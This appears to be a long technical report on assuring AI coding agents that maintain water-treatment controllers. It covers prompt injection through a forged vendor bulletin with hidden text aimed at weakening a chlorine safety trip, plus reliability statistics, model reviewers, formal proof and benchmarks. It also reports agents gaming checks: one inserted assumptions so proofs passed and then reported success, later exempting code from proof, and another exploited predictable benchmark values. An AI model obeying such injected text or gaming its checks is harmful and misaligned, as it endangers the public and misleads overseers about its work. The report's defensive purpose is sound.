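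Part 4-2 comes closest to this problem in its rules on mobile code, meaning outside scripts that can run without anyone installing them. CENELEC's draft requires controls based on an integrity check before such code runs and, from level 2, an authenticity check too. The hidden line has much the same effect as mobile code once an agent reads it, but these rules do not cover it because it is a sentence in a document.

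IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025), a guide to applying the IEC 62443 series to internet-connected equipment, describes the traditional trust model as assuming that users and devices inside the perimeter "act and operate responsibly", which does not hold here. The guide contrasts this model with zero trust, in which a system authenticates and authorises every request for access. Zero trust would help only a little, because the agent is entitled to make the request.

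A forged bulletin could also fool an engineer, but an engineer would not see the hidden white text and would probably call someone before disabling part of a safety trip. That text could also reach, on the same afternoon, every utility whose agent reads the bulletin.

### Limiting the damage

The vendor may offer test results showing that its agent resists injection. These are useful, but attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better. A buyer should therefore give more weight to limits that hold even when the agent follows the attacker's instructions than to these results.

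One such limit separates reading from writing. An agent with no write access reads the bulletin and fills in a short form with the affected version, the corrected version and the file's checksum. An ordinary program checks the form and passes it to a second agent, which never sees the bulletin. A sentence about trip logic can't get through a field that accepts only version numbers. The attacker could still supply a false version number, so the utility should confirm the number with the supplier through another channel. This arrangement works less well for repairs that require the agent to understand a long technical explanation.

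Next, the script compares the old and new programs. For this job, it would accept only the approved library and a timeout of exactly 30 seconds, so it would reject the shortened trip rule. It must check the exact value because a rule that merely allowed the agent to edit the timeout would also accept 300 seconds. The check depends on the approved list being correct, and a large port changes too many lines for such a simple comparison.

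Loading the program should require a person. The reviewer should see the comparison itself and not rely on the agent's summary, which may be falsely reassuring if the agent has followed a hidden instruction.

The strongest protection is a separate high-chlorine cut-off, with its own sensor and wiring, that the agent cannot reach. Part 3-2 already calls for separating safety-related equipment from the rest of the plant, physically or logically. In the example, the trip rule shares a controller with the software under maintenance, as it does in many small plants. An independent cut-off would limit the overdose even if every other measure failed, but it would not restore disinfection after an attack that stopped the pump.

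### Agents that run in a supplier's cloud

Many agents send code to a model on the supplier's or another company's computers. IEC adds the cloud service provider to the roles in the series, but the asset owner still decides what risk is acceptable. The owner traditionally controlled how each function was designed and built. When an outside computer performs the function, the owner needs a secure connection and also has to authenticate the service and check that it performs as expected.

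The guide discusses "trustworthiness" for this purpose, meaning an ability to meet expectations that others can verify, both at the start and throughout use. Remote attestation, in which a computer supplies cryptographic proof of what it is running, could show that the supplier has not swapped the model, but not that the model gives good advice. A component certificate is similarly limited because it may cover the harness on the utility's workstation but not the part that determines what is written, which is elsewhere and which the supplier changes on its own schedule.

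Some requirements for remote access are directly useful. Under CENELEC's draft, a component must monitor and control access from untrusted networks at every level. From level 3 up, it must also refuse a connection unless it is approved by someone in an assigned role, who can do so with a physical switch. The utility could keep that switch off except during agreed maintenance.

The rule on ending remote sessions was clearly written for human users. A component can meet it by closing a session after a period of inactivity, but an agent that checks a reading every few seconds would never trigger the timeout. The buyer should require a fixed limit on session length and a manual stop, and test both during an installation.

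The utility also has to decide what data may leave the site. Data confidentiality rules can protect controller code in transit, but the supplier's model has to read it. Running the model on site keeps the code there, but makes the utility or a contractor responsible for securing the computers that run it.

### How much risk does compliance leave?

In *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Labs quotes Scott Reynolds, a past president of ISA, as saying that a plant that follows IEC 62443 should have "little risk from embedded AI". He reasons that zones and conduits allow only traffic the owner has explicitly permitted, so the firewall blocks the AI from communicating outside its zone unless the owner allows it. Lee Coffey of Rockwell Automation, which sells industrial control and security products, likewise thinks AI does not fundamentally change how plants should manage cybersecurity.

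Reynolds is largely right about the case he describes. If a control system arrives with an AI feature that nobody requested, strict zoning prevents plant data from being sent to the system's maker. Basic controls seem to be missing in many organisations. Labs cites an IBM survey in which 13% of organisations reported breaches involving AI, and 97% of those lacked proper AI access controls. But these figures come from company IT and do not show how many organisations without a breach lacked the same controls.

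The owner of a maintenance agent has to open the channels that Reynolds would close, because the agent must read material from outside and change code inside. According to a presentation on NIST's website, no standards exist for agentic AI in production environments, and IEC acknowledges that the current IEC 62443 series discusses neither zero trust nor trustworthiness.

Some vendors in the same article recommend more than zoning. Mike Carr of Xona Systems would keep AI tools from directly accessing production equipment and have a person approve any change the tools recommend for critical infrastructure. Lauren Blocker of Rockwell warns that unexpected changes can be a sign of compromise even when they come from authenticated accounts. Both companies sell security products, but the bulletin attack supports their advice.

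The remaining risk therefore depends on the agent's permissions. Compliance with the series plus careful human review may leave little extra danger if the agent only drafts patches on an isolated machine. If it can load programs into the controller, compliance still leaves open the most direct route to physical harm, so the utility needs the additional limits.

### Revisions under way

The main European work on the series concerns the Cyber Resilience Act. CEN-CENELEC (2025) describes a project to turn parts of IEC 62443 into harmonised standards for that law. Once the EU has formally cited a harmonised standard, it presumes that products built to that standard meet the corresponding legal requirements. The project's two draft amendments add a full evaluation method for components and a new risk management practice for developers. None of the main changes CENELEC lists concerns AI. Both drafts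 could still change, and the one on development is planned for publication in August 2027, a few months before most of the Act's duties begin.

A broader revision of the development standard is also in progress, and BSI's *BS EN IEC 62443-4-1 Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025) is an October 2025 draft for comment. IEC's committee is revising other parts to account for emerging technologies. The committee's guide to internet-connected equipment is an interim document that expires automatically after four years.

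A position paper on industrial AI (ISA, 2025) gives the IEC 62443 series a key role in making AI systems secure and reliable. The paper only sets out a direction, so a vendor cannot claim to comply with it. An ISA technical report from the same year describes how owners can build, check and maintain their plant's overall protection. The documentation a utility keeps when following that report is the most natural place to record an agent's permissions and the reasons for them.

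ISA prohibits anyone from entering its standards into AI tools, and from using AI to create derivatives of them without written permission from its chief executive. A utility that wants an agent to check patches against the standards would need that permission, or its staff would have to write the agent's security requirements themselves.

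## How many trouble-free changes would show that an agent is reliable

A vendor that cannot get its agent qualified may offer the agent's record instead, such as 200 patches without an incident. A utility can use that record to calculate an upper limit on the agent's failure rate. The limit is usually higher than one might expect from the record, and it depends on assumptions that an AI agent can easily violate.

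### What a clean record supports

Suppose each change has the same probability p of being faulty, and one result does not affect the next. The chance of n clean changes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, so the limit is about 3/n once n is above 30 or so.

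| Clean changes | Time at 20 a month | 95% upper limit on faulty changes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 month | 13.9% |
| 100 | 5 months | 3.0% |
| 240 | 1 year | 1.2% |
| 2,995 | About 12 years | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |

An agent that gets one change in 100 wrong still has a 37% chance of completing 100 changes in five months without a failure, so that record cannot distinguish it from a much better agent. A single failure increases the number of changes needed. With one failure, it takes about 4,740 changes to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000.

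### Testing the product instead

The rate of faulty changes can differ greatly from the rate of failures in the plant. Suppose a controller receives ten changes over its life, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling the trip unnoticed. After the tenth change, there is about a 1% chance that the trip no longer works, which is the most SIL 2 allows from all causes combined. Another faulty change might affect code that seldom runs and do no harm for decades. A contract should therefore specify whether a promised failure rate is per change, per demand on the trip or per hour of running.

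Testing is an impractical way to show that software will almost never fail, because it would take too long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a requirement of no more than one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A single copy that just met this requirement would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear. Butler and Finelli also extrapolated from the way programs improve as testers remove bugs. For six experimental programs, finding the last bug that had to be removed to make them reliable enough would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

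Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion from a simple rule. If a program has run for some time without failing, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, it has an even chance of running for as long again. A thousand hours without failure therefore give even odds of another thousand, which is no help to someone who needs a billion. A repair also weakens the old record because it may add a new fault, and the only remedy they saw was to run the repaired program for a long time. If an agent patches a controller every month, each version runs for only about 730 hours.

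The chlorine trip has a much easier target. According to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), 4,602 demands without a failure show with 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If a test rig can stage one demand a minute on a spare controller, the test would take just over three days. The utility could repeat it after every patch, while the same claim about the agent would take more than a decade to support.

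Bishop and colleagues describe a similar case at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Experts could not agree that its protection software met a target of 1 in 10,000. The regulators accepted 1 in 1,000 after a review of the whole plant, which also had a simpler hardware protection system. Later testing supported that weaker figure.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier paper and noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment can recognise a wrong result. They also rejected a claim some readers had attributed to them, that nobody can ever show better than 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000. What an assessor can show depends on the system and the evidence available.

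### Adding evidence from before the trial

The 95% limit uses only the clean record. Bayesian statistics also uses what the assessor believed beforehand, called the prior, and revises it as results arrive. If a method has succeeded in all n attempts and the assessor has no prior information, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 100 clean patches, the chance that the next one is faulty is therefore 1/102, or about 1%. Claiming much higher reliability requires a strong prior with a scientific basis.

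Experts find it hard to state a complete prior, so Bishop and colleagues ask them for only one belief and assume the worst about everything else. This is a form of conservative Bayesian inference. They wrote about demands on a safety system, but the same arithmetic applies to software changes because each one also either succeeds or fails.

Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that an agent's failure probability is at most 1 in 2,000 (y), leaving a 1% doubt (x). In the worst case, the agent fails with probability y if the assessor is right and fails every time if the assessor is wrong. The chance that the next change is faulty is then x + y − xy, or about 1 in 95.

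Fifty clean changes improve that figure to about 1 in 1,750, because an agent that always failed could not have produced them. An assessor who began only 90% confident would reach about 1 in 780. The result depends mostly on the assessor's initial confidence, which is why less than three months of evidence seems to replace 12 years. A vendor's assurances cannot justify 99% confidence, though success rates measured in controlled tests might help justify it.

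The figure never falls below 1 in 2,000, however many clean changes follow, unless the assessor also gives some probability to there being no faults. Bishop and colleagues think an expert could reasonably do so for a simple design with some formal verification. The trip rule might fit that description, but nobody can reasonably suppose that a language model will never make a mistake. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) extends the method to the worst-case chance that software will keep running without failure, which is closer to what a plant operator wants to know.

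### Assumptions that an agent can break

All the changes must come from the same agent. If the supplier replaces the model every eight weeks, the utility collects about 37 changes per version, which lowers the upper limit on the failure rate only to 7.8%. A supplier with 100 such customers could collect 2,995 changes in about six weeks, but the customers would have to run the same version with similar instructions, tools and permissions.

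Past tasks also have to resemble future ones. If 2,950 of the 2,995 clean changes were routine library updates and only 45 altered control logic, the limit for control logic would be 6.4%. Near-identical tasks add less evidence than the same number of varied tasks, since an agent that handles one correctly will probably handle the rest.

Changes to the same code can affect one another too. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests on real open-source projects. Requests that started from code containing an earlier mistake failed about twice as often as those that started from clean code. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.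 *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adds that if test results may depend on one another, a sufficiently cautious assessor can lose confidence as passed tests accumulate, because a long series of passes may reflect that dependence rather than good software.

The limit also depends on how many faulty changes people notice. If they notice only a fraction d, a clean record of n changes supports a limit of about 3/(n × d). With half of them noticed, 2,995 apparently clean changes support a limit of 1 in 500 rather than 1 in 1,000. If an agent drops the sensor-fault condition from the trip rule, the change will seem sound until a sensor fails. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. The utility should therefore count a change as clean only after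 an independent check.

Finally, the calculation assumes that nobody is choosing the agent's inputs to make it fail. Thousands of trouble-free changes based on bulletins that contain no malicious instructions don't set an upper limit on how often a prompt injection would succeed.

### What a second check is worth

A second check could, in principle, reduce the rate of undetected faulty changes below what a short record can demonstrate. If 5% of changes are faulty and a reviewer misses 2% of those, 0.1% of all changes are faulty and get through. If the reviewer misses 30% because it shares the author's blind spots, 1.5% get through. At 240 changes a year, the first rate gives about one undetected faulty change every four years, and the second gives three or four every year.

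The 2% has to be the miss rate for this author's own mistakes. Scores on planted faults, such as those in Sion and April's study, do not measure that rate.

Engineers have argued since the 1980s about shared mistakes in N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program, all the versions run together, and the system uses the majority result. The reliability gain is largest if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether they do. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities worked separately from the same specification for a missile-launch decision. Each program had to pass 200 tests and was then run on a million more. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

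Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misdescribing the work, which had tested only whether versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli accepted the result but pointed out that such experiments can only disprove independence, and only where failures are frequent enough to observe. Two very reliable programs might run for 100 years without failing together and still share a fault that matters. Littlewood and Strigini explained that even separately written programs fail together because some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. They also accepted that using different versions helps, though much less than it would if the versions failed independently.

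### Shared mistakes among language models

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced programs that passed the first 200 tests. In the million-case trial, at least two programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many programs made the same geometric error, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle enclosing them.

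Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But more than half of the original average came from one very bad program with 10,469 failures, which the others could outvote. The worst groups still failed 419 times. Voting protects well against one poor agent, but much less well against a mistake that most agents make.

Using different models helps only partly. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs by twelve models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, or 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent. When all five came from one model, the share fell to 24%. Failures overlapped even more on boundary cases, such as the largest permitted input. Most of the models were small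 or are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current agents.

Researchers disagree about whether better models share more mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as they grow more capable. But Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures on code. The first two studies relied largely on multiple-choice questions, which offer few ways to be wrong, so the code results are closer to a utility's situation. A buyer should still test the pair of models it plans to use.

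Direct measurements of reviewers are more worrying. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had one company's model review short programs written by another company's model. The faulty programs had already passed the visible tests, so only the harder faults remained. The reviewer caught 10.7% of them in one reading and 30% in eight, but over the eight readings it also flagged 16% of correct programs. If 5% of a utility's changes had faults that survived testing, a reviewer with the same catch rate would miss the faults in 3.5% of all changes even after eight readings. Cuadron and Gupta found that models judging whether finished code was correct were right only 53% of the time.

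Adding a review by a different model is still useful. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents. A fresh session of the author's model plus a review by another model found 56.7% of them, while two fresh sessions of the author's model found 42.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from the other model's ability rather than from its being a different model. Song also could not verify some of the same-model records.

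Unclear requirements limit every reviewer. Dong examined 57 faulty programs that the first three groups of model reviewers had all missed. For 44 of them, two models later judged that the specification did not define the correct behaviour. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer without an outside specification can only check the code against itself. For the chlorine patch, defining a "valid reading" may therefore help more than adding another reviewing agent. A person who knows the plant may have different blind spots from the model, although Knight and Leveson found that programmers share blind spots with one another too.

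A utility can measure how often a reviewer misses the agent's own mistakes, but this is slow in normal service. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 2%, the utility needs to see the reviewer catch 149 such mistakes without missing any. If 5% of changes are faulty, that takes about 2,980 changes, almost as many as the utility would need to show a 1 in 1,000 failure rate directly. The utility can collect the mistakes much faster in trials on isolated machines, provided that someone other than the reviewer can identify them all.

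## Machine-checked proof of the changed code

Tests and reviews only sample what a program does. A proof covers every input the specification allows, so it can rule out a fault, whereas a record of clean changes can only show that the fault is rare. Who wrote the code also matters less when there is a proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it does no harm if a language model writes nonsense while attempting a proof, because a small checking program rejects every invalid proof. How much a proof helps a utility depends on what the specification covers.

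### From a specification to an accepted proof

A specification is a mathematical description of what the code must do. A tool compares the specification with the code and generates proof obligations, which are statements that must all be true if the code meets the specification. A checker then accepts or rejects each obligation.

For the chlorine controller, let a be the number of seconds since the last valid reading. With the new timeout, the specification is:

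trip = (level high AND pump running) OR (a ≥ 30)

Suppose the agent again drops the sensor fault, so its code computes only "level high AND pump running". One obligation is that the code and the specification agree for every combination of inputs. The checker rejects this obligation and may supply a counterexample, such as a running pump, a normal level and 31 seconds without a reading. Tests derived from the faulty code could miss the missing condition even with full structural coverage.

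A single well-chosen test would also find that mistake. Proof has a bigger advantage over testing for errors that appear only in rare circumstances. Suppose the controller counts milliseconds in a 32-bit number, which returns to zero every 49.7 days. The agent's code adds 30,000 to the time of the last valid reading and registers a sensor fault whenever the clock is past that value. If the sensor is dead when the clock returns to zero, the clock drops below that value, so the fault clears and the pump can restart. A tester would see this only by disconnecting the sensor just before the clock resets, which happens once every seven weeks. The proof obligation covers every clock value, so the checker would reject this code.

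Some checkers are automatic solvers, which search for a proof or a counterexample. Proof assistants, such as Rocq and Isabelle, check each step of a proof that a person or an agent has written.

### What DO-333 gives credit for

DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, lets aircraft makers use proof in place of some tests. EASA recognises it under its European number, ED-216. Companies no longer have to justify proof as an alternative method, according to NASA's *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*.

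The supplement requires a notation with an exact mathematical meaning. It also requires a sound analysis, one that never reports a property as true when it may be false. AdaCore, which sells proof tools, explains that such an analysis can replace tests of the executable, except those that show it works on the target hardware. Brown, Delseny and colleagues were more cautious in 2010, when they were helping to draft the supplement. In *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, they expected testing to remain mandatory and to be the main way of checking the executable.

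They also require someone to review whether the formal specification faithfully represents the plain-language requirement, and to justify every assumption, such as the range of a sensor's readings. If the proof is about source code, the company must show that the proved properties still hold after compilation. These conditions apply whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

Structural coverage does not apply to a proof. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, describe four activities that replace it:

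- confirming that the proof covers each requirement completely and that its assumptions hold
- confirming that the requirements give an output for every input, here all eight combinations in the trip rule
- checking that each output depends only on the inputs it should, which would expose an unrequested "maintenance mode" in the trip rule
- reviewing the program for code that no requirement explains

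Only these checks on thoroughness change. The objectives for the executable stay the same, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020).

Airbus has replaced some unit tests with proofs for parts of the software on the A380, A350 and A400M. Its engineers write each function's requirements as a contract, which states what must be true before the function runs and what it then guarantees. They write the function in C, and a tool tries to prove that it fulfils the contract. Moy, Ledinot and their co-authors, most of whom work for companies that use or sell such methods, report that this takes less effort overall than unit testing, especially because it makes maintenance easier. Buyers can see what the evidence looks like in Cofer and Miller's *DO-333 Case Studies*, which applies three kinds of formal analysis to one flight guidance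 system.

### Agents that write both the code and the proof

The Airbus engineers wrote their contracts by hand, but in *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write the specifications, code, tests and proofs. The agents, which used GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8, wrote security software for the German company secunet, where Philipp works. They worked in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for proof, and kept revising until the proof tool and the tests passed. A human supervisor gave general direction and reviewed the work but wrote no code or proofs.

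The tool discharged 49,280 proof obligations, and the project ran 1,600 tests. About a tenth of the obligations came from a data structure that a person had written. How much the proofs established varied a good deal:

| What the tool proved | For which software |
|---|---|
| The code computes what a mathematical model specifies | Standard hashing and encryption, one key-exchange method, certificate parsing, the human-written data structure |
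| The code has no run-time errors, such as overflow or reading outside an array | All post-quantum cryptography and all network protocols |
| Nothing | Random-number source and network sockets, which Philipp excluded from proof |

The second kind of proof doesn't show whether the program does its job, and it failed to catch two serious defects. In FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers, the agent wrote an encoder that was correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. Standard test vectors for the larger versions exposed the error. In SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent swapped two fields when deriving the encryption keys. The initial handshake succeeded, but the first encrypted message failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. Nobody had specified the properties that these programs violated, so no proof obligation covered them.

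Philipp estimates that supervision took 20 to 40 times less effort than comparable verification by hand. Three of the projects together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. But the ratio comes from FrodoKEM alone, for which a junior developer had needed about 240 hours and the supervisor needed six. That is a factor of 40, which falls to about 20 when review and preparing the agent's instructions are included. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative. Both versions had only the weaker kind of proof, so the estimate does not cover the effort of proving that code does the right thing.

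The agent also cheated on some early proof obligations. When it could not prove them, it inserted commands that made the tool assume the missing facts, and then reported success. Philipp forbade this, but the agent later exempted many pieces of code from proof, which had much the same effect.

Philipp names several remaining risks. A specification may misstate the standard it is based on. Secrets may leak through small differences in running time, which the project tested for but did not prove absent. The excluded code may be wrong, and the compiler may introduce errors. Nobody separately audited the tests that the agents generated.

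### FORGE and what it leaves unproved

Most industrial software is not written in a language designed for proof. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built FORGE, a system that lets an agent work in ordinary Java, and tested it on three robot controllers: a small ground robot, the safety controller of an underwater vehicle, and a robot that searches for chemical leaks. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the Java. FORGE translated it into three formal models and passed them to three verifiers that look for different faults, such as a broken contract or a state in which the controller gets stuck. Any failure became an instruction for the next attempt.

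All 15 runs with verifier feedback passed every verifier within three rounds, while none of 30 single attempts did. In another 15 runs, the agent saw only compilation and translation errors, and every resulting program failed at least one verifier. This is good evidence that verifier feedback, and not just repeated attempts, produced the improvement. The programs were short (about 220 to 620 lines) and similar in structure.

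The translation from Java code to models is the weakest step. Wei and colleagues have not proved that it preserves the code's meaning, so a verifier could approve a model that differs from the real program. FORGE also derives its contracts from the Java, not directly from the written requirements. If an agent dropped the sensor-fault condition from a Java version of the trip rule, the contract could omit it too, and the proof would still succeed. A separate check looks for requirements that no code is marked as implementing, but it cannot establish whether the implementation is correct. The researchers therefore describe the output as evidence for an engineer to review.

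### Proving that only the intended behaviour changed

Few old controllers have a formal specification, and writing a complete one for a small patch would rarely be worth the cost. A utility can instead use the old program as the reference and prove how the new one differs from it. For the trip function, the claim has two parts:

- If a < 10 or a ≥ 30, the new program trips exactly when the old one does.
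- If 10 ≤ a < 30, the new program trips exactly when the level is high and the pump is running.

The second part is the approved change, so the hazard study can focus on those 20 seconds. The first part would reveal any other change the agent had made to the rule.

Such checks are useful because patches are often wrong. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that 14.8% to 24.4% of post-release fixes for major operating systems were incorrect. The paper distinguishes three standards of agreement between the old and new versions of a program. Full equivalence requires both versions to behave identically everywhere, including their bugs. Partial equivalence requires this only where the old version finishes running. Conditional equivalence requires it only where the old version already behaved correctly, so the new version can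 fix bugs.

The researchers' tool for C programs uses a language model to propose contracts for old functions that have no specification. A conventional verifier checks each contract against the old code and rejects it if it is wrong. The contract needs to cover only the results that the rest of the program uses. For example, if a function returns a chlorine level and display text, a contract about the level is enough to show that a patch to the text cannot affect the trip.

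The team tested the comparison on 272 pairs of programs, 125 of which were labelled different. When the tool reached a verdict, it never called two different programs equivalent. On a separate set of 51 small programs, it obtained usable contracts for 36 to 40, depending on the model. These programs averaged about 20 lines, so the result does not show that the method works on a whole control system.

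The tool treats the old code as correct wherever it runs without faults such as memory errors or overflows, so it would report the new timeout as an unwanted difference unless the utility stated the exception. The guarantee also covers only runs in which both versions finish, so it doesn't rule out a patch that makes the controller hang, in which case the controller may never trip the pump. The utility would need a separate check for hangs, such as a hardware timer that stops the pump if the program stops responding.

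Porting calls for a related method, translation validation, in which a tool checks each translated program instead of trusting the translator. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) applies it to 519 C programs that a language model had translated into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. In the paper's system, AI agents write a proof that the Rust program never does anything the C program could not do, and Rocq checks the proof. The system proved 486 translations correct, found three wrong and left 30 undecided. The average check took 23.3 minutes and cost $2.91.

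At that price a buyer could reasonably ask for proof of every function in a port, wherever proof is possible. But a port proved to match the old program also keeps its mistakes. The proof also gives no protection where the C program's behaviour is undefined, such as when it reads past the end of an array, because the definition then allows the Rust program to do anything. The utility should also ask whether a proof tool exists for its controller's language. The tools described here work on C, Rust, Java or Ada, but many PLC programs are written in ladder logic, a language of circuit-like diagrams.

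### Faults that a correct proof misses

Suppose the utility proves the trip function correct. That excludes some faults completely and has no effect on others.

| Fault | Does the proof exclude it? | What else could find it |
|---|---|---|
| The code omits the sensor-fault condition | Yes | A test based on the requirement |
| The fault clears when the clock returns to zero | Yes | A test at exactly the right moment |
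| Rejected messages restart the timer | Only if the specification says "valid" | A second reader of the requirement |
| Thirty seconds is too long for this water main | No | The hazard study |
| The sensor is stuck at a normal level | No | A second sensor |
| The compiler produces wrong machine code | No | Tests of the executable |
| The controller is too busy to trip in time | No | Timing analysis and tests on the real hardware |

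Other formal tools can deal with some of these. Airbus, for example, uses one to calculate the longest time a program can take to run. But no analysis of the code can show that 30 seconds is safe or that the sensor works. The longer timeout makes a sensor failure a little worse, since the controller may rely on an old chlorine reading for 20 seconds longer.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains why such faults survive by distinguishing three gaps. The unsafe timeout falls in the requirement gap, the difference between what people want and what they wrote down. The stuck sensor falls in the model gap, the difference between the real world and the conditions that the developers assumed. A proof can close only the third gap, which arises when a check accepts code that violates the written requirements under the assumed conditions.

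Agents can make the first two gaps more dangerous because they search hard for anything that passes the check. Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent assigned to speed up a data store. The benchmark used predictable values, and the agent made the store six times faster by regenerating those values on demand instead of storing them.

The researchers argue that people generally cannot be certain they have closed these two gaps, except for narrow, fixed tasks. For a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, people can state the requirement exactly and list every input. The trip rule, with three conditions and eight combinations, is nearly as simple. But a proof about the rule covers only its logic. Similarly, the circuit's timing or power use would need its own requirements and assumptions.

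Proof is still worth having despite these gaps, because code from human programmers has them too. Maintenance also starts from a better position than new development. If the old trip rule has protected the plant for 15 years, people have had time to notice many of its bad requirements and false assumptions. A proof that most of the rule's behaviour is unchanged means that some of that experience still applies, although it doesn't cover the new 20-second value.

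Krentsel and colleagues recommend monitoring important assumptions while the system runs, and using evidence from operation to revise the requirements and assumptions. The utility could raise an alarm if the chlorine reading stays exactly constant for an hour, since a working sensor's readings would normally vary a little. Someone would then need to investigate and, if the sensor was stuck, add that failure to the hazard study.

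### Who controls the specification and the tools

If the agent writes the specification, it can misread the requirement and then prove that the code meets the wrong specification. The specification for a trip rule is only a few lines long, so an engineer who knows the plant can write it, or at least check it line by line. Large systems are harder, but DO-333 allows companies to use proof selectively, so a utility could prove the trip function and test the display code.

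The agent should not be able to change an approved specification. It also must not be able to weaken the proof in other ways, as Philipp's agent did. Philipp relied on instructions and human review to prevent this, because some code, such as network sockets, has to be exempt from proof. An automatic check is easier in maintenance, because the script that compares the old and new programs can also detect when a patch adds an assumption or exempts more code, and block installation until a person approves the change.

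A proof can also succeed because the claim being proved is true whatever the code does. For example, any code satisfies a contract that applies only when the sensor is both working and faulty. The first version of FORGE generated obligations that were trivially true, so the researchers added a check for them. Charalambous and colleagues' tool also looks for conditions that can never occur. A buyer can also test for this problem by deleting the sensor-fault condition from a copy of the code and confirming that the proof then fails.

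The proof tools themselves may contain errors. A proof assistant that checks every step with a small program is easier to trust than a large automatic solver, but the rules on tool qualification apply to either one if it replaces other checks. The compiler is a further risk, since most proofs concern source code. A compiler with its own proof of correctness can reduce this risk. One example is CompCert, which *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. But many old controllers only work with their manufacturer's compiler. Airbus analyses the machine code that its compiler produces, and AdaCore suggests running the integration tests twice, once with the program checking its own contracts and once without, and comparing the results. A utility can run AdaCore's comparison on a spare controller if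 the controller's programming language supports such contracts.

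## Controlled tests of agents on maintenance work

A proof covers only one change and the properties that somebody specified for it. To learn how often an agent produces sound changes, a buyer has to give it many jobs whose correct results are known. Researchers ran many such tests in 2025 and 2026. The best agents scored from under 8% to nearly 100%, depending on the work and what counted as success, so a buyer can learn little from a score without knowing how the researchers marked it.

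### What the latest tests measured

Most tests of coding agents follow the design of a benchmark called SWE-bench. Researchers choose a fault that an open-source project has fixed, then give the agent the problem report and the code as it was before the fix. The agent's patch must pass hidden tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it, and must not break any tests that already passed.

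Newer tests are more demanding. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) includes security patches and marks each change against criteria from maintainers, who decide what a project accepts. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses company code that is not on the internet. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) describes SWE-CoWork, in which the agent works in a simulated company where requirements are scattered among 26 colleagues and sometimes conflict. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026), Pan, Zhang and colleagues asked agents to make three successive changes to the same project.

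| Test | Size | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0, by Cognition | Large changes to open-source projects | A weighted mark, or zero for failing an essential criterion | 45.5% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Real-SWE, by Specific Labs | 10 tasks, 640 runs | The run resolves the task | 38.8% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| SWE-CoWork, reported by Faisal | 101 assignments, 11 models | The agent completes the whole assignment | Under 8% (Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra) |
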